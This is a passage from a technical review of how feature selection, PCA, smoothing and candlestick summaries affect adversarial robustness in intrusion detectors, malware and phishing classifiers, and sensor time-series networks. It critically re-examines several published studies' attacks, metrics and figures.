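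However, at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, networks with 12 features were easier to fool than networks with 30. Even without an attack, they missed 4–5% of malicious flows, compared with less than 0.2% for networks with 30 or more features. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when a network has only 12 heavily weighted features, even a small change disturbs an important one. Similarly, in the earlier calculation with 25 and 9 equally useful features, averaging fewer features left more inputs close to the boundary.

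elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU. At ε = 0.5, attacks on this undefended network succeeded less than 30% of the time. Attacks on adversarially trained ReLU networks with four or five hidden layers and all 123 features succeeded more than 50% of the time. When the deep networks used tanh or ELU instead, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. They conclude that a simple design gives better protection than adversarial training of a deep network.

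### Does the number of features explain the result?

The same ε allows a larger total change when there are more features. At ε = 0.5, the largest possible change has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √12 = 1.7 with 12 features and 0.5 × √123 = 5.5 with 123, 3.2 times as long. To compare attacks of similar ℓ2 length, one could compare the 12-feature result at ε = 0.3 (length 1.04) with the 123-feature result at ε = 0.1 (length 1.11). elShehaby and Matrawy don't make this comparison and report the success rates mainly in graphs.

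Many flow features describe the same packets, so an attacker often can't change them separately. For example, delaying some packets changes the flow's duration and the total, average and longest gap between packets. Neither norm therefore describes the attacker's options well, and an equal ε may not be fair.

The F-test also suits this attack. When every feature has a standard deviation of 1, the F-test ranks features in nearly the same order as the distance between their class means, which is measured in the same units as the attacker's budget. Selection may therefore have helped by dropping the features whose class means were closest together, and 30 features chosen at random might not have done as well.

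The comparison with adversarial training changes the number of features, the depth and the training method together, and depth alone could account for much of the gap. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, varied the depth on the same traffic dataset with the number of features fixed at 78. Under the fast gradient sign attack at ε = 0.1, the share of malicious flows detected fell from 70% with one hidden layer to 28.5% with three and zero with five, but depth had no such effect on MNIST.

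Isolating the effect of the features would require training one-layer networks adversarially on 30 features and on 123. The 2026 draft also doesn't specify the attack or budget used in adversarial training, and a network trained against small changes may not resist attacks with a budget of 0.5.

elShehaby and Matrawy themselves attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. A ReLU neuron has a slope of zero whenever its input is negative, so the attack gets no gradient through it. If this explains the advantage, the ReLU networks are less robust than they appear. But the evidence for masking is mixed. Deeper ReLU networks contain more places where the gradient can vanish, yet they were easier to fool. The iterative attacks also usually beat the one-step attack, as they should without masking. Attacking the ReLU networks with changes computed on a tanh network, or with a gradient-free attack,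 would help to settle this.

It is also unclear which flows they attacked. Their figures for clean accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 6% of the test flows were malicious. If they attacked the whole test set, the success rate would mostly count harmless flows that the network misclassified as malicious, and those errors do not help an intruder evade detection.

elShehaby and Matrawy also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the success rates. The confidence drop, which they define as the fall in the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, was smallest in the deepest networks. They conclude that attacks make these networks confidently wrong, but that would require the correct class to lose most of its probability. They may instead have measured the probability of whichever class the network predicted.

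### Removing the features that an attack changes most

McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues, in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, developed an earlier framework that weighs accuracy against the number of features exposed to an attacker. They used CICIDS2017, another public traffic dataset, and trained a classifier to recognise distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. Their selection method works as follows:

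1. Train the classifier and attack it with fast gradient sign.
2. Remove the feature that the attack changed most.
3. Retrain on the remaining features and repeat.
4. Choose the feature set with the best accuracy under attack.

This raised accuracy under attack from 58.6% to 78.6% without lowering clean accuracy. Cutting to about 50 features was enough to cancel the effect of the attack at ε = 0.05, and cutting to about 20 was enough at ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.15, cutting to about 20 reduced the effect but did not cancel it.

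McCarthy and colleagues altered only the malicious flows, which made up 48% of the data. If accuracy includes the unaltered harmless flows, it can't fall much below 52%. An accuracy of 58.6% would then mean the classifier detected only 14% of the altered malicious flows, and 78.6% would mean it detected 55%. Detection would have improved more than accuracy did, but almost half of the altered malicious flows would still evade detection.

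The ranking in step 2 is questionable because the fast gradient sign method normally changes every feature by exactly ε. The size of the change differs between features only in special cases, such as when a gradient is zero or a value reaches the end of its permitted range, so it is a poor measure of how useful a feature is to the attacker. Multiplying the change by the gradient would show how much each feature contributes to the attack, at least for small changes.

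Ordering the features by importance gave a different trade-off. The set of 20 features that McCarthy and colleagues preferred gave fairly good accuracy under attack but only about 85% accuracy on clean data. They also acknowledge that a realistic attack cannot change some features, such as the destination address and port, because the packets would then not reach their target.

### Four reduction methods on malware data

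Meymani and Razavi-Far compared PCA, permutation importance, recursive feature elimination and mutual information. Their data describe more than 11,000 malware samples, each with over 260 features, and the task is to attribute each sample to one of 16 classes representing hacking groups. They trained a fully connected neural network and four other kinds of classifier, and tested three attacks:

- **Label flipping** changes the labels of 5% or 15% of the training data, choosing examples near an SVM's decision boundary.
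- **The backdoor attack** adds 0.01 to every second feature in 20% of the training examples and gives them the attacker's chosen label. The researchers then add the same pattern to the test examples.
- **The universal perturbation** adds a single number to every feature of every test example. The attack tries 1,000 numbers between −ε and ε and uses the one that most increases the average loss across the classifiers.

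Label flipping and the backdoor both involve poisoning, so only the universal perturbation tests evasion. Meymani and Razavi-Far used budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 on standardised data.

They summarise each result with a mitigation score, which subtracts the accuracy lost to the attack after reduction from the accuracy lost before it:

score = (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) before reduction − (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) after reduction.

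A positive score means that the attack causes a smaller drop after reduction. However, the score can rise merely because clean accuracy fell:

| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Reduced features | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The mitigation score is 30 − 20 = +10 points, even though the reduced classifier is less accurate both with and without the attack. The formula can be rearranged as the gain in attacked accuracy plus the loss in clean accuracy, so every point of clean accuracy lost adds a point to the score. The score can also be negative when reduction improves both accuracies. If reduction raised clean accuracy from 80% to 95% and attacked accuracy from 60% to 70%, the score would be −5 points.

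Meymani and Razavi-Far acknowledge that the score measures relative improvement, but they publish only the scores, so readers can't tell which positive results reflect better accuracy under attack. The table gives the accuracy-based scores under the universal perturbation and lists the neural network first.

| Classifier | PCA | Permutation importance | Recursive elimination | Mutual information |
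|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| SVM | Slightly positive | Strongly positive | Slightly positive | Positive |
| Decision tree | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Random forest | Negative | Negative at 0.25, positive at 0.5 | Mostly negative across all attacks | Negative at 0.25, positive at 0.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | Strongly negative | Negative at 0.25, positive at 0.5 | Negative at 0.25 | Positive |

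For the neural network, all four methods also had moderately positive scores under the poisoning attacks. Meymani and Razavi-Far calculated a second set of scores from macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. On these scores, permutation importance and mutual information still had large positive values for the network under every attack. PCA had moderately positive scores, and recursive elimination had a negative score under the stronger universal perturbation. Meymani and Razavi-Far's overall conclusion that PCA often reduces robustness therefore doesn't apply to their neural network.

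The universal perturbation is also a weak test. When the attacker adds c to every feature, a linear score with weights w shifts by c·Σwᵢ, and positive and negative weights mostly cancel in that sum. With 260 weights of equal size and random signs, the shift is typically √260 ≈ 16 times smaller than under the worst ℓ∞ attack of the same size. A classifier could therefore resist this perturbation and still fail against projected gradient descent.

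Adding the same number to every feature may also favour feature selection over PCA. Adding 0.5 to 260 features changes an example by an ℓ2 distance of 8.1, but keeping only 50 of those features reduces this to 3.5. PCA may reduce it much less if many features tend to rise together, because the attack then lies close to a high-variance component. Projecting the data also brings examples closer together, which could explain why PCA did so badly with nearest neighbours.

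This assumes that Meymani and Razavi-Far added the number before reducing the features, which their description doesn't make clear. If they added it afterwards, PCA would have a different disadvantage, because a change of 0.5 is five standard deviations for a component with a standard deviation of 0.1.

### Which traffic features can an attacker change?

Adding the same number to every feature would usually produce an impossible traffic record, because features such as total bytes, packet count and average packet size have to agree with one another. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study of attacks on intrusion detectors, builds universal perturbations that preserve the mathematical relationships between traffic features. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes similar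 restrictions for tabular data in general, including features that must stay fixed and limits on the values a feature may take.

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often standard attacks break such rules. It ran seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, another traffic dataset, and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. An invalid record might have a fractional value in a yes-or-no field, or combine a protocol with a service that doesn't use it. Removing the invalid examples lowered the attacks' measured severity by 52% to nearly 100% in most cases.

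This probably underestimates what a careful attacker could do. Grini and colleagues discarded the invalid examples from attacks that ignored the rules, so they counted only valid examples found by accident. An attack that searched only among valid changes might find more.

Implementations also differ in which features they change. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, fast gradient sign and the basic iterative method changed 99% of the numerical values in one dataset and none of the categorical ones. elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 experiment used 123 inputs from a dataset with 88 original features, so at least 35 of the inputs must be yes-or-no columns created from categories. If the attacks could give these columns fractional values, larger feature sets may have looked more vulnerable partly because they allowed more impossible changes.

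A defender could also select features by whether an attacker can change them. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) proposed simulating an attack on the traffic itself, measuring how close each feature gets to the value the attacker wants, and deleting the least robust features.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, score features from knowledge of how networks work. They give each feature five numbers between 0 and 1, multiply them and take the fifth root. The numbers depend on:

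- whether changing the feature would break the connection, as with the destination address
- how many values the feature can take
- how many other features it is correlated with
- whether the attacker can reach it, since the other computer sends the replies
- whether changing it means altering the whole flow, as with an average

If any of these is zero, the total is zero. For example, suppose the average length of the packets an attacker sends is correlated with three other features. It gets 0.5625 for the correlations, 0.5 for being an average and 1 for everything else, so its score is (0.5625 × 0.5)^(1/5) = 0.78. elShehaby and Matrawy call a score of zero low, a score of at least 0.87 high and anything in between medium. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of the 88 features score low and 31 score high.

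Keeping only the low-scoring features hardly affected clean accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, another traffic dataset, the neural network's accuracy fell from 98.83% to 98.79%. Traffic datasets often contain more features than a detector needs. *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection* (2024) cites a random forest that reached 99.86% accuracy on CICIDS2017 with 22 features, while the best classifier in the same comparison needed 52 to reach 99.87%.

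elShehaby and Matrawy then tested an attack that adds random bytes to real packets without using any knowledge of the model. They ran it on two kinds of traffic, TCP and UDP. The table gives the share of attempts that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

| Classifier | TCP, before selection | UDP, before selection | Both, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
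| Convolutional network | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |
| SVM | 22.5% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feature selection could not improve the fully connected network, which was not vulnerable to this simple attack. It did remove a real vulnerability in the convolutional network and the SVM, though only to this attack.

They also tested stronger attacks on UNSW-NB15 that satisfied some of the rules for valid traffic. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 59.7% of attempts and a gradient-free attack on 19.8%. Replacing the high-scoring features with a fixed value before classification lowered both success rates to zero, while adversarial training lowered them to 3.9% and 0.8%.

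An attack must fail if the attacker can't change any of the remaining features. This protection depends on correct feature scores, which in turn require assumptions about the attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy generally assume that an attacker can't change the replies from the other computer. But when malware contacts a server that the attacker runs, the attacker controls those replies too. The attacker may also be able to move the server to another country or use a different port, so features derived from its location or port aren't always safe.

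Gradient attacks may not be the main threat. elShehaby and Matrawy consider simple changes such as random padding more practical than gradient attacks. They note that outsiders can rarely inspect or query an intrusion detector, and cite other researchers who found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade one.

### When a few cheap features remain

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for phishing websites. It uses a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate, and assigns a cost to every change an attacker could make. Improving a feature of the page's presentation by one level costs 1, which represents up to a day of work. Improving a feature of the site's infrastructure, such as its age or traffic, costs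 4 per level because it takes weeks.

The study tested logistic regression and three classifiers built from decision trees, but no neural networks. For each phishing site that a classifier detected, the study searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would make the classifier label the site legitimate. This search finds the exact minimum up to a total cost of 18 and uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

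| Features kept | Median cost of evasion | Sites that evade at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 2 | 31% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | 2 | 28% |
| 7, presentation only | 1 | 62% |

Keeping only presentation features halved the median cost of evasion. Keeping mostly infrastructure features barely helped, because that set included the site's security certificate, which an attacker can obtain for free within a day. With all 30 features, three features accounted for more than 80% of the changes in the cheapest evasions. Removing many features that are expensive to change, but keeping a cheap one, can therefore leave the attacker's costs almost unchanged.

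The results depend partly on the assigned costs. When Allagan and colleagues made it impossible to give infrastructure features a fully legitimate value, 17–19% of phishing sites could no longer evade the tree-based classifiers that used mostly these features. The median cost for the remaining sites was still 2.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue that removing every changeable feature from a Windows malware detector isn't realistic, since an attacker can alter almost any feature at least partly. They instead chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower without the program's source code, such as the number of sections in the file, whereas a standard feature set for this task has several thousand. They use these features in a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature's value rises. Non-negative weights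 protect a linear detector against an attacker who can only add features, and the monotonic classifier extends this protection to nonlinear detectors.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic classifier. They use this result to learn a transformation from examples of attacks. Suppose malware calls one Windows function three times, and the attacker replaces one of those calls with an equivalent function. The counts for the two functions change from 3 and 0 to 2 and 1, but their sum remains 3, so a transformation that adds the counts cancels the effect of the replacement. Li and Vorobeychik's merging of equivalent words worked similarly for spam. The guarantee for the learned transformation holds only if training covers every kind of change the attacker can make.

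## Feature selection, PCA and trend extraction on sensor time series

Sensor readings come in a fixed order and each usually resembles the one before, so a practitioner can reduce the data either by cutting the number of features in each reading or by summarising each feature over time. Alemany and Pissinou tested both approaches under the same attack and found that most of the methods they tried made a network easier to fool. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison.

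### The body-sensor study

Alemany and Pissinou used MHealth, a public collection of recordings from body-worn sensors. They took one person's recordings of 12 activities, in which each reading has 22 features describing body motion and vital signs. A small recurrent network classified the activity, using LSTM units to carry information from one reading to the next. Without preprocessing, its input was a window of 100 consecutive readings.

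They compared this baseline with seven preprocessing variants:

- PCA with 6, 11 or 18 components.
- Random forest selection, which keeps the features with above-average importance in a forest of decision trees. It kept nine.
- Low-variance selection, which drops the features that vary least. It kept 11, which together held 91.1% of the variance.
- An exponential moving average with a window of 20 readings.
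- Candlesticks, each covering 20 readings.

The attacker used the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and had full knowledge of the network. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages, as explained below.

| Preprocessing | Features | Clean accuracy | ε for 30% attack success | Change in robustness at ε = 0.80 | Implied attack success at ε = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
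| None | 22 | 97.93% | 0.51 | – | 41% |
| PCA | 11 | 96.71% | 0.40 | +24.39% | 31% |
| PCA | 18 | 98.80% | 0.76 | −43.90% | 59% |
| PCA | 6 | 95.00% | 0.34 | −60.98% | 66% |
| Random forest selection | 9 | 96.11% | 0.13 | −31.71% | 54% |
| Low-variance selection | 11 | 91.32% | 0.15 | −65.85% | 68% |
| Candlesticks | 22 | 92.78% | 0.11 | −60.98% | 66% |
| Moving average | 22 | 96.48% | 0.51 | −7.32% | 44% |

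Alemany and Pissinou conclude that PCA helps only when the number of components is close to the data's intrinsic dimension, and that feature selection and candlesticks help the attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues also found a gain from PCA for a linear SVM on smartphone activity data.

### Two distances that look interchanged

Every published change in robustness is a multiple of 1/41. For example, 24.39% is 10/41 and 65.85% is 27/41. The simplest explanation is that the attack succeeded on 41% of windows without preprocessing, and that the changes are relative to this figure. If so, PCA with 11 components lowered attack success by 10 percentage points, and low-variance selection raised it by 27.

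The implied rates in the PCA rows have a problem. With 18 components, attack success would have to jump from 30% at ε = 0.76 to 59% at ε = 0.80. With 11 components, it would rise only from 30% at ε = 0.40 to 31% at ε = 0.80. Swapping the two distances makes both curves smooth, with 11 components reaching 30% at 0.76 and 31% at 0.80, and 18 components reaching 30% at 0.40 and 59% at 0.80.

The table probably has the two values reversed. As printed, PCA with 11 components is less robust than the baseline by one measure and more robust by the other. With the values switched, it is more robust by both. A smaller error is that the text gives the 60.98% loss for candlesticks at ε = 1.0 instead of 0.80.

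PCA does less well on precision, the share of windows labelled as a given activity that really show it. Above a budget of 0.68, all the techniques lowered precision, from 0.33 to at most 0.11. Only PCA raised it below that budget, from 0.48 to as much as 0.84. At ε = 0.80, PCA with 11 components had lower attack success than the baseline but also lower precision. Such low precision is hard to reconcile with an attack that fails on 69% of windows, unless a few classes make up most of the test data.

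### How much could be chance?

Alemany and Pissinou report one value for each variant, with no spread over repeated trainings. That spread could be large, judging by some of their results. Random forest selection kept nine features, and low-variance selection kept the same nine plus two more. A network can learn to ignore two extra features, yet with them clean accuracy was 4.8 points lower and attack success was 14 points higher.

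They also trained the same kind of network while adding features one at a time in order of variance, and accuracy stayed at about 94% from nine features onwards. Low-variance selection with 11 features is one step in that series, but its accuracy in the main comparison was 91.32%. Since two trainings on what seem to be the same features differed by three points, the moving average's 7.32%, or a three-point difference in attack success, looks like noise. The losses of 13 to 27 points are less likely to be noise, but a few repeated runs would have tested this. *Jespipe* (2021), a testing framework by the same authors, would make such runs easier. It reports faster testing but doesn't mention a repeat of this study.

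The split between training and test data is another weakness. The published counts of 136,646 training windows and 24,114 test windows add up to the number expected if a window started at every reading of a single recording of about 160,860 readings. Neighbouring windows therefore share 99 of their 100 readings. If Alemany and Pissinou assigned windows to the two sets at random, almost every test window had a near-copy in the training set. The clean accuracies would then be weak evidence of accuracy on a new recording and no evidence of accuracy on another person's data.

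The variants differ in more than their preprocessing, too:

| Variant | Readings or candlesticks per window | Values per window | Training windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2,200 | 136,646 |
| PCA, 11 components | 100 | 1,100 | 136,646 |
| Moving average | 5 | 110 | 136,726 |
| Candlesticks | 5 | 575 | 6,831 |

A moving average leaves the number of readings unchanged, so the shorter window was unnecessary, and the comparison changes both the smoothing and the amount of input. Candlesticks do shorten the series, so the network trains for fewer steps. At the stated batch size of 512 and 250 passes through the data, the baseline network took about 66,750 training steps and the candlestick network about 3,500. This difference may partly explain why candlesticks did badly.

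### Was the attack strong enough?

The perturbation budgets in this study are very large. If normalisation put every feature between 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 could turn any window into a flat line at 0.5. All activities would then look identical, and the network would misclassify every window except those from the activity it assigns to flat lines. Unless one class dominates the data, an attack that succeeds on only 30% of windows at ε = 0.51 would have missed most of the available adversarial examples. If the features were instead divided by their standard deviations, ε = 0.80 would still allow a change with an ℓ2 norm 80% as large as that of a typical window.

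The number of attack steps may explain this. Alemany and Pissinou used IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and reported the attack's learning rate, batch size and confidence setting, but not its number of steps. The toolbox's default in May 2020 was 10 steps, according to code collected by mlcodepatterns, a website that catalogues recurring code changes. Al-Najjar and Megyeri took 100 steps from each of 10 starting points. LSTM units can also shrink the gradient, as Bao's sigmoid units did.

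A weak attack may follow the gradient well in one network and get stuck in another. The ranking of the variants would then reflect how easy each network is to attack in 10 steps. The high success rates after feature selection come from attacks that did succeed within their budgets. The low rates for the baseline and for PCA with 11 components are less certain, because a stronger attack might raise them.

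### Codimension does not explain the ranking

Alemany and Pissinou attribute their results to codimension and to how well the training examples cover the space around the data. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of MHealth at 9 to 11, since accuracy levelled off at 9 features and 11 features hold about 91% of the variance.

Both methods give rough estimates. The variance method would count a duplicated feature twice, though the copy adds no dimension. The accuracy method finds how many features the task needs, which may be fewer than the data have. Even if the estimate is right, it gives the wrong ranking. The table shows the codimension the estimate implies for a single reading, assuming the reduction keeps as many of the data's dimensions as it can.

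| Variant | Dimensions | Codimension | Implied attack success at ε = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 11 to 13 | 41% |
| PCA | 18 | 7 to 9 | 59% |
| PCA | 11 | 0 to 2 | 31% |
| Low-variance selection | 11 | 0 to 2 | 68% |
| Random forest selection | 9 | 0 | 54% |
| PCA | 6 | 0 | 66% |

The baseline has the highest codimension and the second-lowest attack success. PCA and low-variance selection with 11 dimensions have the same codimension, but one has the lowest attack success and the other the highest.

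Alemany and Pissinou mistakenly argue that feature selection raises codimension because it doesn't map the data into a lower-dimensional space. Keeping 11 of 22 features projects the data onto 11 dimensions, just as PCA can. Dropping one feature removes one input dimension and lowers the dimension of the data by at most one, so codimension either falls or stays the same.

The estimate also applies to single readings, but the attacker changes a window of 100 readings. Body movement is fairly smooth, so the 2,200 values in a window are far from independent. The codimension of the windows is probably high in every variant, but nobody has measured it.

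Coverage is a more promising explanation for PCA with six components, which may merge activities that differed along the discarded directions, than for feature selection. Both selection methods kept all the training windows, and a given number of examples covers a low-dimensional space better than a high-dimensional one. A simpler explanation for feature selection, as for the spam filter with fewer words, is that a network with nine or 11 features has less evidence to rely on when an attacker changes all of them. PCA with 11 components, by contrast, still combines all 22 features.

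The result for low-variance selection does count against variance filters, because dropping low-variance features seems to have hurt, though only in a single run. One might expect it to help, since the same ε moves a low-variance feature by more standard deviations. Nine of the 22 features held 84.8% of the variance, so on average their standard deviation was about 2.8 times that of the other 13.

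### What a moving average removes

The exponential moving average of the reading x(t) is

x′(t) = αx(t) + (1 − α)x′(t − 1), where α = 2/(c + 1).

With a window of c = 20, α is 2/21, or about 0.095. How much of an attack survives depends on how fast the change varies over time:

| Change to the raw readings | Share that remains after smoothing |
|---|---|
| One reading | 9.5% at that moment, then fading |
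| Same shift on 5 consecutive readings | 39% by the end |
| Same shift on 20 consecutive readings | 86% by the end |
| Same shift on 100 consecutive readings | Almost 100% |
| Wave that repeats every 25 readings | 37% |
| Up and down on alternate readings | 5% |

The last value is exactly 1/c, so a longer window suppresses alternating changes more. A constant shift passes through unchanged for any window length, so an ℓ∞ attacker who knows about the smoothing can shift a smoothed reading as far as a raw one. The same was true of the plain average of 20 readings earlier.

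Smoothing can still help against such an attacker. If the network relied on fast fluctuations that were easy to fake, smoothing would stop the attacker from using them. But smoothing also shrinks the real signal. If an activity involves a movement that repeats every 25 readings, the average cuts both that movement and an attack with the same rhythm to 37% of their original size, so the attack is as large relative to the signal as it was before.

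### What a candlestick removes

A candlestick keeps the first, highest, lowest and last readings in its window unchanged, while an average reduces the effect of any single reading. Suppose the 20 readings in a window range from 1.0 to 1.4, and the attacker raises one of them to 2.0. The average rises by at most 0.05, but the candlestick's high rises from 1.4 to 2.0.

An attacker needs to change only one reading in 20 to raise the high or lower the low. In many cases, four changes are enough to move all four values in a chosen direction. Moving the extremes inwards takes more work. To bring the high down to 1.2, the attacker must lower every reading above 1.2.

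Ordinary sensor noise gets through in the same way. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a moving average with a window of 20 cuts its standard deviation to 22% of the original, while the highest of 20 such readings still has a standard deviation of about 52% of the original. Candlesticks therefore discard most of the readings without the averaging that could have made up for the loss. This would fit their low clean accuracy.

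Chen, Shur and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner*, studied the financial version of this problem. They built perturbed examples for a network that recognises candlestick patterns, and trained it on those examples to make it more stable. They did not set out to test whether candlesticks are safer than raw prices.

### Attacks on the transformed series

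This filtering affects an attack only if the attacker changes the raw readings. Changes to the smoothed series go straight to the network. For example, an experiment that allows changes of up to ε on the smoothed series lets the attacker make its values alternate by ±ε. To produce the same pattern through the moving average, the raw readings would have to alternate by ±20ε.

Alemany and Pissinou do not state outright which series they attacked, but they write in a caption that the attacker "knows and uses the distribution of this processed data". This suggests that they attacked the transformed series, which is also the default in common attack software. For feature selection, the choice of series makes no difference. For the moving average, attacking the transformed series means that the experiment tested a network trained on smooth data, not the protection that smoothing gives.

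With PCA, the advantage of 11 components might disappear or even reverse if the attack changed the sensor readings instead of the components. When each of the 22 features moves by ε, a component that weights them equally moves by 4.7ε, so a budget of ε on the components limits the attacker to 21% of that movement. Attacking the components may also explain why 18 components did worse than 11. The seven extra components vary least, and if one has a standard deviation of 0.1, a change of 0.80 moves it by eight standard deviations.

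*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of series can matter. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while two monitors record beam losses, and a convolutional network classifies windows of this two-channel series. Before classification, the software subtracts each channel's mean within the window, divides by its standard deviation, and pads the start with zeros so that every window has 630 values per channel.

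Many changes to the finished series are impossible in practice. Each channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 by construction, so raising a single value creates a window that no raw signal could produce. An attacker who changes the raw signal also can't change the added zeros.

Fink and colleagues attacked the network with projected gradient descent in several ways, using two software packages. They then ran each result through the real preprocessing to check whether it still fooled the network within the allowed limits. Without an attack, the network's accuracy on the 296 test windows was 93.9%.

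| Attack | Software | Robust accuracy as reported | Robust accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal, full preprocessing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Raw signal, full preprocessing | IBM toolbox | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Raw signal, mean and standard deviation held fixed | IBM toolbox | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Added zeros open to change | IBM toolbox | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Finished series | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

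Attacking the finished series made a fairly robust network look almost defenceless. Preprocessing does not explain all of that 67-point gap, because this attack was also not bound by the rule that most of the noise must be common to both monitors. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat success rates on transformed data as success rates against a real sensor. If Alemany and Pissinou did attack the transformed series, their candlestick figures may exaggerate the danger in the same way.

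Fink and colleagues also point out that when windows overlap, one reading appears in many windows, and a real attacker can change it in only one way. Attacks that treat each window separately, as most do, can give the same reading a different value in each window. Fink and colleagues instead searched for a single change to a recording that would fool the network on 16 consecutive window positions. They found one that changed its output from "channeling", the label for a well-aligned crystal, to "partial well". This was one demonstration on one recording.

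The study compares attacks, not preprocessing methods, so it doesn't show whether normalisation helps. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice the budget, without lowering clean accuracy.

### Filters against slow attacks

The moving-average arithmetic implies that a filter should stop attacks that vary quickly but fail against slow ones. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in one-second clips of ten spoken commands and in recordings of the electrical emissions of 20 household devices, such as a monitor and a table fan.

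They used a low-pass filter to remove everything above a cutoff frequency from the recordings, trained an 18-layer residual network on the result, and repeated this for a range of cutoffs. Their own attack adds one fixed signal to every recording. While computing that signal, they penalised any frequency at which the attacked recording was more than twice as strong as the original, so the signal stays mostly within the frequencies that the filter has to let through.

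| Data | Attack | Success, weakest filter | Success, strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | Ordinary attacks | 40% | Under 20% |
| Spoken commands | Attack at the data's own frequencies | About 40% | At least 32% |
| Household devices | Ordinary attacks | 70% | Under 40% |
| Household devices | Attack at the data's own frequencies | About 82% on average over all cutoffs | About the same |

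Success here is the share of originally correct predictions that changed. The comparison isn't quite even, because Coda and colleagues set the strength of each attack so that all had similar success under the weakest filter. An attack that needed more power to reach that level used the same power against every filter. They also computed every attack on a network without the filter. A white-box attacker could have optimised against the filtered network directly, so 32% is a low estimate of what a filter would let through.

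### Smoothing as part of a larger defence

The broadest recent test, in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025), covers 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard time-series benchmark. It applied five simple preprocessing steps, one at a time, to the input of InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series. Smoothing with a bell-shaped weighted average over 10 readings lowered clean accuracy only from 82.3% to 81.3%. The other four steps, which add noise or set random parts of the series to zero, lowered it to between 75.2% and 77.9%.

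Smoothing therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but Han reports robust accuracy only for combinations of the steps. The better combination averages the outputs of six networks, one trained for each step and one trained without any. The table compares this combination with the undefended network and with adversarial training, under white-box attacks that could change each value by up to 0.1.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner |
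|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 48.6% | 43.7% | 44.6% |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 57.9% | 53.8% | 52.0% |
| Average of six networks | 83.9% | 62.9% | 55.9% | 57.2% |

The average of the six networks did better than adversarial training and took less than a third of the training time. How much smoothing contributed is unknown, because Han doesn't report a comparison with the average of six networks trained without any of these steps, which might have given part of the gain. Four of the six networks include random steps. Han's explanation of why these steps help assumes that the attacker computes the gradient under one random draw and the network then uses another. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws.

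Research on forecasting is further behind. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) proposes filtering the series before a language model makes its forecast, because adversarial training of models this large takes too much computation. It leaves the evaluation of this filtering to future work. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) describes adversarial research on time series as comparatively limited, with forecasting less explored than classification.

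The other available result for PCA on activity data concerns poisoning. In *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), reducing MNIST to 32 components made the poisoning 12% to 26% less effective and raised the error by less than one point. On smartphone activity data, the same defence reduced accuracy more. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained networks on sensor series after PCA, feature selection or candlesticks and then attacked the raw readings.
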